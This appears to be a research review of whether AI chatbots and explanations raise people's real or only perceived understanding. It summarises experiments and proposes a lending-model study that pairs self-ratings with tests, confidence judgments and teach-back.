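In an earlier experiment, reported in *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Elsayed and Verheyen (2024) asked 170 students in spring 2023 how well they understood the way ChatGPT works, rather than anything it had explained. The average rating was 4.17 out of 7. Then 80 of the students explained step by step how ChatGPT produces its responses, while the other 90 read a university's warning against submitting AI-generated text.

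Ratings fell among the students who wrote an explanation, as in other studies of the illusion of explanatory depth. They rose among those who read the warning, a result Elsayed and Verheyen had not expected. The warning was about fraud, the chance of getting caught, and text based on unreliable or non-existent sources. It contained very little about how ChatGPT works, so the students had little reason to think they understood it better.

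Neither group took a test, so we can't tell from the study whose ratings became more accurate. Elsayed and Verheyen also excluded students who wrote things like "I know how it works" instead of an explanation. These may have been some of the most overconfident students, and excluding them could have made the reported fall larger or smaller than the real one.

### Chatbots that make people work

If ready-made answers give people a false sense of understanding, a chatbot that makes them do some of the thinking might help. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared four chatbots in an experiment with 85 students and graduates in December 2025 and January 2026. All four ran on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The standard chatbot answered questions in full. The second asked users to put its answers into their own words and corrected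 their mistakes, the third presented them with counterarguments and common misconceptions, and the fourth used hints to guide them through a problem.

Participants had up to 8 minutes to learn about a university-level concept and up to 15 minutes to solve a logic puzzle with coins and a balance scale. After each task, they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question. A researcher graded the answers using a marking scheme. The table shows results for two of the groups on the concept task.

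| Chatbot | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) | Grade (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.65 | 1.90 |
| Own words | 4.32 | 2.36 |

People who had to use their own words rated their understanding lower and got better grades, and Eleftheriou and colleagues conclude that this design aligned perceived and actual understanding best. Users of the standard chatbot had the lowest grades on both tasks, averaging 1.40 out of 4 on the puzzle.

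Only one difference in grades is well established. The hints group did much better on the puzzle than the standard group (*d* = 1.14, *p* = .002 after correction for multiple comparisons). The advantage of using one's own words was also fairly large on both tasks (*d* = 0.74 for the concept and 0.70 for the puzzle), but with about 21 people per group it was not quite significant on either.

The evidence on ratings is even weaker. The paper's table of questionnaire results compares each of the other chatbots with the standard one on "Understanding", but four of the six comparisons have exactly the same figures as the grade comparisons, so it is unclear whether the table tests the self-ratings at all. The difference between 4.65 and 4.32 may be due to chance. The paper also contrasts the standard group's rating of 4.65 with its score of 1.40, but the rating is from the concept task and the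 score is from the puzzle.

The chatbots also differed in more than effort. The standard one gave long, complete answers, while the others usually kept to a paragraph or two and offered quizzes and summaries. Because everyone used a chatbot, the experiment cannot show whether the standard one leaves people more overconfident than a textbook would.

### A tutor that raised both ratings and scores

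Making people work does not always make them more modest. In a November 2026 experiment, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (*Turning Errors into Successes*, 2026) taught 400 adults to write equations for fences, such as one around a yard with a gate. Everyone had failed a similar problem beforehand. After each of three practice problems, one group saw only the correct equation. A second also read an explanation written in advance by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and a third read this explanation plus Gemini's comments on any mistake they had made. The fourth chatted with a Gemini tutor, which asked guiding questions and gave the answer only if the learner had not found it after six replies.

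Participants then rated how well the instruction had prepared them and took a five-question test. The three groups with explanations or tutoring felt better prepared than the group that saw only correct answers, but they did not score significantly higher on any type of question. The differences below, in standard deviations, are calculated from the published statistics.

| Measure | Difference from correct answers only | 95% interval |
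|---|---|---|
| Feeling prepared | +0.33 | +0.11 to +0.55 |
| Score on harder versions of the practice problems | +0.19 | −0.03 to +0.42 |
| Score on a problem like the entry question | −0.06 | −0.28 to +0.16 |
| Score on a problem combining several features | −0.15 | −0.38 to +0.07 |

On harder versions of the practice problems, people may have improved about as much as they thought. But on the last two types of question, explanations probably helped less than people thought, if at all.

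In this case the most effective method, the tutor, also produced the highest ratings. Compared with people who only read explanations, its users felt better prepared by 0.52 standard deviations and scored 0.24 higher on harder versions of the practice problems (*p* = .048). They also practised for about twice as long (13 minutes instead of seven), which may explain some of the improvement.

The self-ratings were less informative about what individual users could do alone. Within the tutor group, people who solved more problems at the first attempt did better on the test than people who solved them with the tutor's help, but they did not feel better prepared. If anything, each problem solved with help went with a larger increase in feeling prepared (0.28 standard deviations) than each problem solved unaided (0.14), though this difference was not significant.

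This may also explain why Gemini's users gave high ratings while people who had to put Llama's answers into their own words gave lower ones. A guided conversation usually ends with the right answer, which feels like success, whereas trying to restate an explanation is more likely to show people the gaps in their understanding.

### More confident, but overconfident?

*Evaluating a Custom Chatbot in Undergraduate Medical Education* reports a small trial in which medical students tried both a chatbot and conventional materials. The students felt more confident about applying information after using the chatbot, but their test results did not consistently improve, and some got worse. The researchers warn of an "illusion of mastery". However, people who become more confident without learning more may only be correcting for having underrated themselves before. To find out, researchers need students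 to predict their scores in the same unit as the test.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports predicted and actual scores for 704 people on a six-question test. On average, they scored higher than they had predicted. People without AI assistance underestimated their scores by 0.93 questions, and people with an ordinary AI assistant by 0.53. Differences across the study's five conditions were not significant (*p* = .219). If the assistant did raise confidence relative to performance, it brought people's average prediction closer to their average score.

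The study also compared people's confidence in their right and wrong answers. When someone had worked without AI, there was a 75% chance that they were more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. With the AI assistant, the chance was 70%, and this difference was also not significant. These results therefore don't support the assumption that AI assistance makes people overconfident in general. However, a six-question test is a small sample of what people know, and they were making predictions about test answers, not rating an explanation.

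### High ratings from other AI models

Some developers ask language models to judge explanations, which is faster than finding human readers. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tested whether such judgments predict what people learn. They used a strategy that a computer program had learned for finding a faulty part in an electrical circuit. The best test splits the remaining suspect parts most evenly, since either result then rules out about half of them. DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned the program into plain-English explanations, with help from smaller models that specialise in code.

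Those two models and a third, o3-mini, then scored the explanations. For two older tasks, they scored the same method's explanations higher than hand-written templates that had helped people learn in earlier studies.

People did not benefit in the same way. Of the 144 participants in the analysis, 62 read the model-written explanations, 42 read short ones by experts and 40 read none. All of them then chose tests for 15 problems with circuits, water pipes and ordered lists. The three groups did not differ significantly on any kind of problem. Among the 56 people who had done well on their first problem, those who read the experts' explanations made clearly better choices on circuits than those who read the models' explanations (*d* = 0.97). This result comes from an exploratory analysis of small groups, so it needs replication.

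Ai and colleagues think the model-written texts were too complex for the task. The judging criteria may have encouraged this, since they included depth and level of detail. The experts, by contrast, had kept to the central rule. The high ratings came from the AI judges, not the learners, so the experiment is not evidence that learners were overconfident. Like the outside researchers who fill in Hoffman's Goodness Checklist, the judges could approve of an explanation that nobody learns from.

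### Chatbots that explain another AI system

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) tested explanations of an AI system's own behaviour. Their 306 participants judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI model that was right 70% of the time. One group received no explanations. Another had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including feature attributions. Two groups got the same explanations from scripted chatbots. The last group could ask a GPT-4 chatbot anything, and it chose suitable explanations and put them into words.

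The groups given explanations rated them about equally for completeness, coherence, clarity and usefulness. But the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the others on "objective feature understanding". He and colleagues measured this by asking participants to name the three features that had mattered most to their decision and comparing the answers with the model's SHAP ranking.

This measure is imperfect because participants named their own reasons, so a lender who knew exactly what the model relied on but disagreed with it would get a low score. Disagreement is an unlikely explanation here, though, because the GPT-4 group's final decisions matched the AI's advice 89% of the time, at least as often as any other group's. The GPT-4 group was also the most likely to abandon a correct answer for bad advice. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, participants kept their answer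 57% of the time on average without explanations, 29% with the dashboard, and 11% with GPT-4.

In August 2026, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (*Can AI Help Explain AI?*, 2026) showed 128 people seven charts that explain AI models, once alone and once with a text by a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With the text, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and it rose for every chart. They did not test demonstrated understanding. They list this among the study's limitations and acknowledge that people may have understood more or may only have felt that they did.

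The texts probably did improve people's actual understanding somewhat, since they explained things such as what the colours in a heatmap meant. But they also contained material that could impress people without helping them understand the model. GPT-5.6 Sol was told to include any relevant improvements in accuracy, and it ended its text on a heatmap of a circuit board by reporting that such heatmaps had helped inspectors find 93% of defects instead of 82%. Perceived understanding rose the most for this chart, by 0.53 points. Although each text had six parts, people spent only about 5% longer on pages that included one, and the difference was not significant. Either the texts saved people time on the charts, or many people did not read the texts closely.

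An earlier version of the experiment, run in October 2025 with GPT-4o and 63 different participants, found a rise of 0.43 points, so the newer model did not clearly raise perceived understanding any further. It is unknown whether the newer model would improve demonstrated understanding. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), a report on research in progress, still treats this as an open question for conversational explanations of AI in general.

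Gemini 3.5 Flash, which explained fences, is the newest model named in any of the experiments that included a test. Neither it nor GPT-5.6 Sol was among the strongest models by the end of 2026. A stronger model might misread fewer charts or ask better questions as a tutor. But better writing alone may not be enough, because the students who questioned ChatGPT about zippers judged their understanding less accurately than other students who had exactly the same texts.

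## How should self-ratings be combined with tests?

Researchers need to test understanding before they claim that an explanation helps people understand an AI system. Self-ratings are still worth collecting, because people act on how well they think they understand.

### What test scores leave out

People may avoid a system that makes them feel lost, even if they understand it well. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) compare this to a study of university teaching by Deslauriers and colleagues. Students in classes with active exercises learned more than students in lectures but felt that they had learned less, apparently because they mistook the extra effort for a sign of failure. From test scores alone, the university could not have known that students might resist the better method.

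Ratings can also show where users get confused. A single item takes seconds to answer, so a developer can include one after every screen, which would be impractical with a 20-question test. If ratings drop at the screen with the feature attributions, the developer can examine that screen first.

The strongest reason to keep self-ratings is that researchers cannot detect misplaced confidence without them. In *Explainability in Focus*, a report on a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, Stumpf, Teso and Daly warn that overconfident users may rely on a system too much and underconfident users too little. In an experiment described in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people made decisions alone, then with an AI's prediction, then with an explanation as well. Adding the explanation did not make them more accurate, but their average confidence rose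 from 3.61 to 3.81 (*p* = .010). For each extra point of confidence in their own first answer, people's odds of switching to a conflicting AI recommendation were about 42% lower.

Schuff and colleagues found a similar mismatch. Their 200 participants studied 20 restaurant reviews that a simple program had labelled positive or negative, predicted its labels for new reviews, and rated statements such as "The system behaves in a predictable manner". For some participants, the researchers added random noise to the program's calculations. These participants predicted its labels much less accurately but did not rate it as significantly less predictable. With only 25 people at each noise level, the study could have missed a modest drop in ratings. Still, the researchers needed both measures to show that people were doing worse without clearly noticing.

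Schuff and colleagues also report that ratings of predictability predict accuracy, although the simple correlation was only .05. The link appeared in a statistical model that allowed for curved relationships and held other measures constant, including trust in the system. They suggest the curve may explain why earlier studies found no link, but trust may be the better explanation, since the estimated curve was gentle. People who trusted the program more rated it as more predictable but predicted it less accurately, which could have hidden the link in the simple correlation. In either case, a developer who has only the ratings can't use them to find the people who predict well.

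### The case for leaving ratings out

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, argue that researchers should not accept self-reports as measures of understanding at all, because a self-report cannot separate a sense of understanding from the abilities that should come with it. They consider this especially important when the people giving an explanation and the people receiving it have different interests. For example, a bank that has to explain its refusals may prefer that applicants feel they understand and therefore don't appeal. If high ratings counted as proof of understanding, the bank could meet its obligation with a text that only reassures applicants.

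Critics of self-ratings are right that the ratings don't establish comprehension, and a regulator assessing a claim of comprehension should ask for test results. But the false sense of understanding that worries these critics is a gap between how well people feel they understand and how well they actually do, and researchers can only find that gap if they measure both. Studies should therefore include self-ratings, though not as evidence that anyone understood.

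### Understanding as a set of abilities

Researchers who use a test must decide what to test. Speith and colleagues propose treating understanding as a set of abilities, which they sort into six clusters. The examples from the lending platform are invented.

| Ability | Example on the lending platform |
|---|---|
| Recognising | Reads "−7" as seven points off the predicted risk |
| Assessing | Notices when a prediction is unreasonable or unfair |
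| Predicting | Estimates the model's output for a new applicant |
| Intervening | Finds a change that would lower the predicted risk |
| Explaining | Describes how the applicant's details lead to the output |
| Designing | Could specify the parts of such a model and how they work together |

The clusters form a rough pyramid with designing at the top, but people can have a more demanding ability without the ones below it. Someone who can explain how the model works may know too little about lending to notice an unreasonable prediction. People also need different abilities depending on their role, since a rejected applicant mostly needs to know what to change, while a loan officer has to notice when the model is wrong. A forward simulation test covers only the third row, so a researcher who uses only that test should claim only that people can predict the model's outputs.

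The difficulty of the tasks also matters within each ability. Buschmeier and colleagues distinguish shallow from deep forms of both "knowing how" and "knowing that". In one of their examples, a short program prints the song "99 Bottles". A learner with shallow know-how can make it start at 77, but stopping it from printing "1 bottles" takes deeper know-how. A test with only the first kind of task would give full marks to learners with either level of know-how.

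People can also pass a test by luck or by repeating an explanation they haven't grasped, so Speith and colleagues recommend asking them to reformulate the explanation or make predictions for a range of altered cases. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) raises the more basic objection that people can reproduce a process step by step without understanding it. It cites John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules. Speith and colleagues accept that abilities may be fallible signs of understanding in a stricter philosophical sense. That distinction hardly matters to a bank, because a loan officer who reliably predicts and explains the model's decisions and catches its mistakes can do the job.

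### Hoffman's methods for revealing a mental model

*Measures for explainable AI* treats users' mental models separately from their satisfaction, and Hoffman's team never meant its questionnaires to test understanding. The article lists eleven methods for eliciting mental models, and the table covers four of them. The table's strengths and drawbacks for teach-back are the ones the article lists for task reflection, a closely related method.

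| Method | What the user does | Strengths | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Predicts an output, rates confidence and gives reasons | Quick | Researchers must justify their choice of cases and analyse the reasons |
| Teach-back | Explains the system in their own words | Can be rich in detail; explaining also helps people learn | Slow to transcribe and analyse; people can overestimate what they know |
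| Glitch detection | Finds what is wrong with an explanation | Helps users discover errors in their own thinking | Researchers must plant the errors; users may explain them away |
| Diagramming | Draws the concepts and how they are connected | Thorough | Takes time |

On the lending platform, a planted error could be the sentence "Having three dependents always lowers the risk by 7 points". A user who knows that the 7 points apply to one applicant should object to "always".

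To score teach-back and diagrams, Hoffman and colleagues suggest breaking an expert's explanation into concepts, relations and statements, then counting how many the user also mentions. Their example, an explanation of cruise control, contains ten concepts, seven relations and six statements. A user who gives three of the six statements would score 50%. This measures only completeness, so a researcher should also count wrong statements. Otherwise, a user who adds five false statements would still score 50%.

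Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one method, because people who do well on one task may do badly on another. In a 2002 study by St-Cyr and Burns, for instance, better diagrams did not go along with better predictions. To limit the work, Hoffman and colleagues suggest giving these tasks to a representative group of 10 to 12 people. If the quality of the participants' mental models matches their performance, later studies can measure performance alone.

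A group of 12 people is good for discovering misconceptions. If a third of all users share one, there is a 99% chance that at least one person in the group will have it. But the group is much too small to show that performance can replace the other tasks. Even a correlation of .60 between performance and those tasks would have a 95% confidence interval from about .04 to .87.

### A study of the loan explanation

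A study on the lending platform could combine ratings with several of these methods. The researcher randomly assigns 192 people to three groups of 64, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between any two groups. Everyone studies the same 20 loan requests with the model's predicted risks. One group sees nothing else. The second also reads a placebic text, such as "The model calculated this risk from the applicant's details", and the third sees the feature attributions. The session then continues in the same way for everyone:

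1. Participants rate several statements from 1 to 5, including "I understand how the model scores loan requests".
2. They predict the model's output for 20 new requests by choosing one of five risk ranges. After each answer, they state how likely it is to be right, from 20% (a guess) to 100%.
3. They rate the same statements again, before seeing any results.
4. They explain in their own words how the model works and look for errors in a flawed description of it.
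5. They see their results.

Hoffman's satisfaction items would not work for the first group, which has no explanation to rate, but the researcher can add them for the other two groups.

| Element | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Group without explanations | People learned everything from the practice cases |
| Placebic group | Any text would have raised the ratings |
| Rating before the test | People judged their understanding by how the test went |
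| Confidence in each answer | Ratings and scores differ only because they are in different units |
| Second rating before results | Ratings fell because people were disappointed with their score |
| Teach-back after the test | Having to explain the model improved the scores |

Studies without a no-explanation group can only rank explanations against one another. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared feature importance scores, counterfactuals with single values and counterfactuals with ranges of values. Only the ranges significantly improved both understanding of the model and demonstrated trust compared with no explanation. Participants also estimated both the true answer and the AI's prediction for each case. The lending study could likewise ask whether the borrower will default as well as what the model will predict. Otherwise, someone who knows a lot about loans but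 nothing about the model could score well on the cases the model gets right.

The confidence judgments are in the same unit as the scores, so subtracting the average score from the average confidence gives overall bias. If people are 60% confident on average and get 45% of the answers right, their overall bias is +15 percentage points. If their confidence averages 70% for right answers and 52% for wrong ones, they can still tell to some extent which answers to doubt. A loan officer with that ability knows when to consult a colleague, even if generally overconfident.

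The drop between the two ratings is harder to interpret, because people may lower a rating just because they are giving it again. Repetition alone could not explain a larger drop in the placebic group than in the informative group, since both groups rate twice. To measure the effect of the test, the researcher could add a control group like the one that copied out text in Meyers and colleagues' experiments.

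Teach-back comes late because it can change the understanding it measures. *Measures for explainable AI* reviews research that found people learn by explaining things to themselves, so an early teach-back could raise test scores above what the explanation alone achieves. It might also lower the ratings. A late teach-back has a smaller drawback: people may draw on the test cases in their explanations, though they can't have learned much from the cases without yet knowing the right answers. A researcher who wants to know how much explaining helps could have a random half of each group do the teach-back before the test.

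In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assessed 60 people's objective understanding and subjective perceptions of AI explanations before and after a chatbot conversation or a reading session. Testing people first shows who improved, but people also learn from the test what to look out for. In the lending study, random assignment already makes the groups comparable, so the first test is probably not worth that risk.

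### One item at a time

Researchers should report each rating item separately. Xuan and colleagues ran an online experiment with 316 people. Some saw feature attributions with only a brief note, while others could also question a chatbot that pointed out what a feature attribution can't show. The chatbot raised the share of correct answers from 49.3% to 61.5%. Ratings of how easy the explanation was to understand did not change significantly, but agreement that it was "sufficiently detailed" fell. This fall was probably a good sign, because users had just learned what the explanation left out. A developer who saw only the average of the two ratings could have concluded that the chatbot made things worse.

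Test questions need the same treatment. For six of the experiment's ten questions, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". Someone who chose it every time would have scored 60%, more than the group without a chatbot scored. Xuan and colleagues therefore also reported results for answerable and unanswerable questions separately. Without the chatbot, people answered 67.6% of the answerable questions correctly but recognised only 28.7% of the unanswerable ones. The lending study could include a few questions of both kinds for the group with feature attributions, after the main test.

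### Four combinations of ratings and scores

The researcher can now sort people by whether their first rating and their test score were high or low. The cut-offs are a policy choice. For example, a bank might count at least 14 correct predictions out of 20 as a high score, and a 4 or 5 on the understanding item as a high rating.

| Rating | Score | Likely situation | What the developer should do |
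|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The explanation works, or the model is easy to predict anyway | Compare with the group without explanations, then test harder cases |
| High | Low | Users are confidently wrong | Find and correct the misreading before anyone relies on the system |
| Low | High | Users know more than they think | Show them their results and keep the content of the explanation |
| Low | Low | Users are lost and know it | Find out where they got lost and rewrite the explanation |

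Users who are confident but wrong are the most dangerous, because they have no reason to ask for help, so the developer should start with their wrong answers. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, people who saw heatmaps of what influenced an AI agent identified its goal correctly 22.5% of the time, slightly less than the 25% expected from guessing. For every goal, the most common answer was wrong. This suggests that many users misread the heatmaps in the same way. If so, showing them more heatmaps would not help.

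Correcting a misreading usually takes more than a warning. In Xuan and colleagues' experiment, people recognised 49.7% of the unanswerable questions when the chatbot only told them what a feature attribution can't show, and 65.7% when it also gave them a different explanation that answered what they wanted to know. The developer should also check whether the users were right about something the test didn't cover, such as which features matter most.

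Users who rate their understanding low but score well on tests may ignore a system they could use well. Simplifying the explanation would be a mistake, as it might remove the part that helped them learn. Seeing their test results should make them more confident. But if they do poorly at teach-back, where they explain the system in their own words, the low rating may be accurate.

Users who do not understand an explanation and know it are safer than they seem, because they can ask a colleague or decline to use the system. The developer can use their ratings of individual items and a short interview to find out what to rewrite.

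Some people will end up in the wrong row by chance. Someone who can predict the model 70% of the time still has a 39% chance of getting fewer than 14 answers right out of 20. Comparing the groups is therefore safer than relying on the number of people in each row. If confidently wrong users are as common in the informative group as in the placebic one, the feature attributions are not reducing the problem.

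### Why one number hides the worst case

Combining ratings and test scores into a single "understanding score" makes it easy for a developer to rank explanations, but it has a problem, which these three invented users illustrate. Both measures are converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

| User | Rating | Score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 30 | 90 | 60 |

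User A is confidently wrong and user C underrates a good understanding, but both get the same average of self-rating and test score. The average can also rise when an explanation makes understanding worse. If a new version raises ratings by 20 points and lowers scores by 10, the average goes up by 5, and the developer will choose the new version even though it leaves people more confident in a poorer understanding.

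If a researcher averages self-ratings and test scores, which explanation ranks highest will often depend on the weights. Baer and colleagues cite a study that compared three heatmap methods using self-reports, tests of understanding and calculated metrics. The best method differed depending on the kind of measure. Averaging the three would still put one method first, but different weights could change which one.

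### The Dagstuhl recommendations

The Dagstuhl seminar brought together specialists in AI and human-computer interaction to design experiments that others could reuse. In a talk there, Timo Speith reported that researchers had proposed nearly 250 properties for evaluating explainable AI across 160 publications, which is a good reason to want common standards. Stumpf and colleagues name consistent and reliable metrics as one of the field's main challenges.

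For understanding, they recommend measuring both what users report and what users can demonstrate, before and after an explanation, and comparing the two. They also suggest asking users how confident they are in each answer and analysing questions individually instead of adding up the scores, since questions differ in difficulty. They offer a procedure rather than a finished questionnaire. They consider scales of self-reported understanding underexplored and give only example statements, such as "I can predict how the model will behave".

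The participants also sketched example studies, not all of which follow the advice. In one, nurses use an AI's urgency ranking to help them choose which patient should get an available intensive-care bed. The nurses rate how well they understand the AI, but the test of understanding is optional. Leaving it out is defensible if the only aim is to choose the right patient, which the study measures directly. But then the researchers couldn't tell whether the nurses who felt they understood the ranking were the ones who did.
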